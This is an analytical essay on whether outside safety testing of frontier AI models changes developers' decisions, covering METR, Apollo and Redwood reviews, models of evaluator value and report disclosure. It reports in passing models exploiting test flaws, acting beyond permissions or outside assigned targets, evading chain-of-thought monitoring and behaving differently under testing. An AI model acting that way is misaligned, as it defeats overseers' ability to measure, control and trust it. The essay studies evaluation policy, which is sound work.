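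In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the four projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Such a check would be closer to the company-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

### From the test to the decision

Outsiders can see what a developer did after a test result, but not what it would have done without the test, and they would need to know both to tell what the test changed. Suppose a developer holds back three of the ten models that tests flag as dangerous. If it would otherwise have released all three, the tests changed three decisions, but if it would have held back two of them anyway, the tests changed only one. Outsiders couldn't tell which had happened, because the public record would be the same.

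METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

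METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI capabilities. It published the report on 26 June 2026. Apollo Research had also tested pre-release checkpoints and found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. Its *Scheming research* lists this finding under the date 9 July.

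Neither result gave OpenAI a reason to hold back the model, but the tests could still have been worth running because an alarming result might have changed OpenAI's plans. We can't tell from reassuring results how OpenAI would have responded to an alarming one.

METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who could examine OpenAI's internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The researchers found several new weaknesses that could have let agents act without proper monitoring or beyond their permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended.

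OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators hadn't verified the repairs. Of these cases, this one most clearly links an outside result to a change, because a company can't repair a specific flaw until someone finds it. But OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system, and its own staff might have found some of the flaws later.

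An earlier case followed the same pattern. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, and OpenAI says its work with the institutes led to rapid fixes. In both cases, the developer and the evaluator wanted the same response to a bad result. Repairing a flaw also costs a developer much less than abandoning a release, so its willingness to make repairs is weak evidence of how it would respond to a result that called for holding back a model.

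OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September 2026, and the UK institute published its findings on the model on 28 September. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's filters for cyber requests switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

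The first customers therefore hadn't seen this result when they decided whether to use the model. OpenAI might have known about it before the release, since the institute tested a pre-release version, but the publication date doesn't show when the company found out. The test also measured what the model did without one of its safeguards, so OpenAI could have accepted the result and still considered the model safe enough to release with the filters on.

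Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope. OpenAI both ran the tests and controlled the release, with no outside evaluator involved.

The hold applied to one version, and by 21 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to passages from its safety report in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in some of them it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards so far.

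The contrast between the two Astra models could have explanations other than developers listening to their own tests and ignoring other people's. The internal result may have been worse, or OpenAI may have been more cautious by late September because of the public reaction to the Hugging Face incident. The Gujarat researchers could rule out explanations like these because they assigned plants to the two audit systems at random. That would be hard to do with AI models, because leading developers release only a few a year and choose which evaluators see them.

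Histories of individual tests can also miss changes that developers make beforehand. A company that expects METR to read its monitoring records may improve its monitoring before METR arrives. The report would then show no flaw, even though the prospect of the test had made the system safer.

### When a result is supposed to lead to a pause

A developer can make a test more influential by committing beforehand to act on the result. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing the risks of more capable models, used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate.

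Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A finding that safeguards are inadequate is therefore no longer enough to require a pause.

The release example shows how much such a condition can matter to an observer. With a prior of 0.2 and a test of quality 0.7, the test was worth 1.02 to the cautious observer, entirely because the manager held every flagged product. If she holds flagged products only when her firm is ahead of its rivals, which is the case half the time whether or not the product is dangerous, the test is worth only 0.51 to him, even though it is just as accurate and she learns as much from it.

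The old pledge was weaker than the commitments in the theory because Anthropic could rewrite it, and later did so. An evaluator who relied on it had to estimate the chance that it would still be in force when a bad result arrived. Under the new policy, the evaluator also has to predict how close Anthropic's competitors will be, which tests of Anthropic's own models can't measure.

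## Whether outside tests of AI systems reduce risk

Supporters and critics of outside testing mostly agree that the developer decides whether to release a model, but they disagree about what the tests change. Their arguments depend on what would happen without a test, whether the people at risk are more cautious than the developer, who learns the result, and whether anyone would act on it.

### Stopping or repairing a release

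The simplest argument for outside testing is that a developer's own checks may fall short when it is about to release a model. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons. Staff who work closely together can talk themselves out of their doubts, and a company with a launch date may press its safety team to narrow the checks or approve the model early. They also cite pre-release tests by the British and American institutes, which found problems that developers then fixed.

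By the sign rule, an outside test can't hurt someone who is more cautious than the developer, provided that the developer would have released the model without the test and nobody else reacts to the result.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members develop the most capable AI models, describes three jobs for outside assessors. They can check the developer's work, test the model with their own methods, or provide expertise the developer lacks, for example in biosecurity.

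These jobs differ in how likely they are to change a decision. Rerunning a developer's test matters most when the original result was close to a danger threshold, because a small correction could move it across the threshold. An assessor with independent methods may find a danger the developer never looked for. Specialists who help with internal tests improve the developer's information, but the developer still judges it by its own standards. The Frontier Model Forum presents all this work as a complement to internal processes, so a warning from an outside assessor has only as much effect as the developer allows.

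### Making promises believable

Testing can also change what a developer does before anyone sees a result. Suppose a customer gains 2 from a model with the safeguards its developer promised and loses 4 from one without them. The developer earns 1 from a sale if it builds the safeguards and 3 if it skips them. A customer who can't check expects the developer to skip them and doesn't buy, so both get 0.

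Now suppose the customer can pay 0.5 for a test that reveals whether the safeguards exist. If the customer commits to testing before it buys, the developer builds the safeguards. The customer gets 1.5 and the developer gets 1, so both gain.

Without that commitment, a customer who expected the developer to include the safeguards would skip the test to save the 0.5, and the developer could then omit the safeguards undetected. In equilibrium the developer omits them one time in eight, and the customer's expected payoff falls to 1.25. The test therefore works best with some commitment, but the customer's commitment is easier to keep than the one the developer would need without a test, because it means giving up 0.5 rather than 2.

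Outside tests could help rival developers or governments if each would hold back a dangerous model only when it was sure the other was doing so. The rival has to see the result and believe it, so a private report to the developer is not enough. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body to oversee auditors, with standards that several governments endorse. Even a trusted test has a risk, because a government that learns its rival is ahead may hurry to catch up.

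Brundage and colleagues also expect audits to give businesses and public agencies the confidence to adopt AI more widely. A favourable audit might lead a hospital to buy a model it would not otherwise have bought. Critics call this false reassurance. Who is right depends on how good the audit is and whether the hospital accepts more risk than its patients would.

### When a pass does harm

*Improving the safety of AI evals* warns that people may take fewer precautions when deploying a certified model than an uncertified one, which could make them less safe overall. Companies that want customers' trust also have a reason to prefer quick, lax tests.

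Passing a safety test is often weaker evidence than failing one. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has shown that it can do so, but one that doesn't may still manage it in conditions the evaluators didn't try. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats test results as lower bounds on a model's abilities. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that a system may also behave differently during a test, which lowers the test's effective sensitivity.

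Evaluators acknowledge these limits. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers the science too new for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. A post on the Redwood Research blog expresses doubt that current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model in about a year's time. Readers of a favourable report may still take it for a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public thinks an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less.

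Reassuring people that a model passed a test does harm only if somebody would otherwise have been more careful. That could be a decision-maker who would have held the model back by default, or a public that would have acted. If the developer was going to release the model, customers were going to use it and the government was going to leave it alone, a pass changes nothing. A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that telling the public a model can't cause a catastrophe yet may make people complacent when they would later wish they had taken AI more seriously.

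### One test, two deciders

An illustration shows how both sides can be right about the same test. The numbers are invented. A foundation pays for an outside test of a new AI model and publishes the result. It judges the outcome by the public's payoffs, which are 1 for the full release of a safe model and −19 for the full release of a dangerous one. Everyone starts with a prior probability of danger of 0.2, and two parties respond to the test:

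- The developer gets 1 from a safe release and −3 from a dangerous one, so its threshold is 0.25. It releases by default and holds a flagged model.
- The regulator gets 1 and −5, so its threshold is about 0.17. It can't ban the model, but it can limit the release to a tenth of customers, which divides every gain and loss by ten. It does so unless the test clears the model.

Without a test, the limited release gives the public an expected payoff of 0.1 × (0.8 − 19 × 0.2), or −0.3.

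Suppose a test of quality 0.7 is run on 1,000 models like this one. It flags 140 dangerous models and 240 safe ones, and the developer withholds them all. Even a limited release of those models would have caused the public a net loss of 0.24 per model tested, which the developer's decision prevents. The test clears 60 dangerous models and 560 safe ones, and the regulator lifts the limit on their release. These models then reach the other nine-tenths of customers, which causes the public a net loss of 0.52 per model tested. The total value of the test is therefore −0.28 per model tested.

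| Test quality | Value through the developer | Value through the regulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.94 | −0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | −0.52 | −0.28 |
| 0.76 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | −0.11 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 1.10 |

Once both parties respond to the test, the total is 4.6q − 3.5, where q is the test's quality. The total is positive when q is above about 0.76, and the clearances also help the public when q is above about 0.83.

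The harm occurs because the regulator is less cautious than the public. If it shared the public's threshold of 0.05, it would keep the limit after a clearance from the test of quality 0.7, because the probability of danger would still be 0.10. The test would then be worth 0.24. But a regulator with that threshold could still make the same mistake by overrating the test. If it believed the quality was 0.9, it would put the probability of danger at 0.03 and lift the limit.

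Now suppose that no regulator was ever going to act. The developer would release every model to everyone, and the same test of quality 0.7 would be worth 2.42. The test's average value therefore depends on how likely the regulator was to step in without it, and on how often the developer holds a flagged model:

| Share of flagged models the developer holds | Chance of intervention above which the test does harm |
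|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 19% |

If the developer is one that responds to flags, a critic would have to be almost sure that the regulator would have acted, but if the developer nearly always ignores them, a modest chance that the regulator would have acted is enough.

### Whether the effort could go elsewhere

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that developers do almost nothing when an evaluation flags a problem. To the writer's knowledge, no outside evaluation has forced a company to do anything, and none has blocked, delayed or constrained a model before its release. The post quotes a plan by Apollo Research that assumes regulations will require both independent audits and action on worrying results, and objects that no such regulations exist.

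The claim about constraints goes too far if it covers repairs, since developers have fixed flaws that outsiders found. The claim is harder to dispute if it covers only whole releases. One commenter replies that regulations exist, including the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. But a law that requires a company to test or report doesn't necessarily require it to act on the result, and the post's argument depends on whether the company has to act.

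The post also argues that evaluation has drawn money and attention away from campaigns for binding rules. In the illustration, a regulator that limits releases raises the public's payoff by 2.7 compared with no regulator. If the developer holds every flagged model, the test is worth 2.42, so a campaign that cost the same would have to raise the chance of regulation by about 90 percentage points to do as well. If the developer holds only 5 percent of flagged models, the test is worth 0.12, and the campaign would have to raise that chance by less than 5 points. The writer advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, and recommends it as an alternative, but any funder could fairly make the comparison.

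Evaluation may also make regulation more likely. Another commenter points out that lawmakers can require tests more easily if organisations able to run them already exist. The commenter who listed existing laws compares this to American drug regulation, where the 1962 requirement to prove that drugs work followed a public outcry over a disaster, but earlier laws had prepared the way. If these commenters are right, some of the value of today's tests comes from decisions that a future regulator will make.

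The post also objects that evaluators assume companies may proceed until someone shows that a model is dangerous, when companies should have to prove that their work is safe. In the illustration, the regulator would then ban every model until a test cleared it. The public would get 0 without a test and −0.58 with the test of quality 0.7, because some of the cleared models are dangerous. Reversing the burden of proof would therefore require better tests than the present default does. The regulator would have to refuse to clear models based on a test with a quality below about 0.83.

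Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts, such as measuring whether a model can help with a cyberattack, from analysing evidence that others have produced. He suspects that, during the main period of risk, outsiders should generate only a small share of the facts needed for a risk analysis, and companies should report the rest. If companies had to prove that their systems were safe, an outside evaluator's main job might be to find gaps in their arguments.

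The post's last complaint is that evaluators aren't independent, because they rely on companies for access and people move between the two groups. A commenter answers that financial regulators also recruit from the industry they oversee, since expertise is scarce. Another reader, replying to Buck's notes, says evaluators choose between access and integrity, and compares this to Arthur Andersen's silence about Enron, a client too big to lose. Buck answers that Redwood could survive without official relationships with developers. An evaluator that couldn't might soften a warning, which has the same effect as using a less sensitive test.

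In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht also sees a political drawback. Opponents of AI regulation can point to the ties between advocates of mandatory tests and organisations that would benefit from them. He proposes that evaluators become more strictly commercial and leave the politics to others, who would commission the evaluations. That would help only if someone other than the developer paid, as the case of the auditors in Gujarat showed.

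### Private and public reports

In the illustration, the foundation would do better to send the result of the 0.7 test to the developer alone. The developer would still hold flagged models and the regulator would keep its limit, so the test would be worth 0.24 instead of −0.28. This works only if the developer is not free to advertise a clearance and the regulator cannot work out the result. If the regulator knew that the developer had tested the model and would have held it after a flag, it could treat the release itself as a clearance.

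A private report also makes sense when the developer is willing to fix a flaw that attackers could exploit in the meantime. Publication is better when the developer won't act. For example, if the developer ignores flags and the regulator limits a release only when it learns of a flag, a private report is worth nothing and a public one is worth 2.18.

Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which the company's board, its relevant executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary. The auditor would state that the summary is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over what to remove. A regulator with the full report could act on details that would be unsafe to publish.

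Readers of such a summary have to trust a conclusion without seeing the facts behind it. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as a criticism. The withheld facts may belong to the company, such as internal records that an assessor reviews, or to the assessor, such as test questions that would be dangerous to publish.

Assessors must also decide how to score a company that refuses to show them something. If they use their best guess, a company that is doing worse than they suppose gains by hiding the evidence. If they assume the worst, companies have a reason to disclose, as in the unravelling argument, but the scores no longer measure the actual risk. Buck recalls that the website AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security for disclosing little, and some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result. An assessor could publish its best estimate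 together with a list of what the company refused to show.

Evaluators have secrets to protect from developers, too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines P as the information a party wants to keep from the other and R as the information it requires from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when each party's P overlaps with the other's R.

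A developer may want to hide its model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), training data and design, though all of these can help an evaluator interpret a result. The evaluator wants to hide its questions and scoring methods, because a developer that knew them could train the model to pass. But the developer may want to watch the evaluator's work to check that it stays within agreed limits, and watching can reveal the questions.

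Evaluators usually reach a model through an interface that the developer runs, so the developer could record every question they ask. Some developers promise certain customers that they won't keep data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. Leaked questions reduce the quality of later tests. In the illustration, a fall in quality from 0.8 to 0.7 would lower the value of a published test from 0.18 to −0.28.

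Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that could see both the developer's and the evaluator's information and pass on only what each needs, though developers would have to give up some control to it. Secure hardware might eventually replace the intermediary, but an early demonstration could run only standard sets of test questions and revealed the model's design to the evaluator. A simpler step would be to give each version of a model an identifying code, so that evaluators could confirm that the version they tested was the one the developer released.

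Keeping a test's methods secret from the developer can make the test worse if the developer knows how to improve it. After METR, then called ARC, audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if they had known its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access to models could give evaluators much of this benefit without giving up their independence. Deeper access also has risks, and the think tank RUSI (2026) charted them for each type of access with input from 39 experts.

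### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The most useful number would be the share of flags that change a release. Outsiders could calculate this if, before each evaluation, the developer filed a sealed statement of what it planned to do if it got no result, if the evaluators cleared the system, and if they flagged a problem. An auditor could later compare the statement with what the developer did. The developer might misstate its plans, but repeated differences between its statements and its actions would expose that.

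Researchers could also test directly whether favourable outside reports reassure people. They could give officials and corporate buyers the same description of a model, add a favourable report for a random half, and compare the restrictions that people with and without the report would impose. Buyers, unlike frontier models, are numerous enough for a randomised experiment. The same study could measure the expectations gap by asking participants what they think a pass means. Answers to hypothetical questions may differ from real decisions, so a stronger study would use actual purchases.

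To measure sensitivity, a developer could train some versions of a model to have a hidden dangerous behaviour and give evaluators a mixture of altered and ordinary versions without telling them which was which. The ordinary versions would show the rate of false alarms. If evaluators caught 14 of 20 altered versions, the estimate of 70 percent would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, too wide to show whether the test was above or below the break-even point in the illustration. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take more than 300 altered versions. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, which would make the estimate too high.

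Brundage and colleagues suggest checking whether auditors who see the same evidence reach the same conclusion. Disagreement would show that at least some of them were wrong, but they could also agree and still be wrong if they shared blind spots.

Whether evaluation takes resources from other work is harder to measure. Foundations could record what they would have funded instead of each evaluation project, and researchers could track what happened to the money when foundations turned such projects down.
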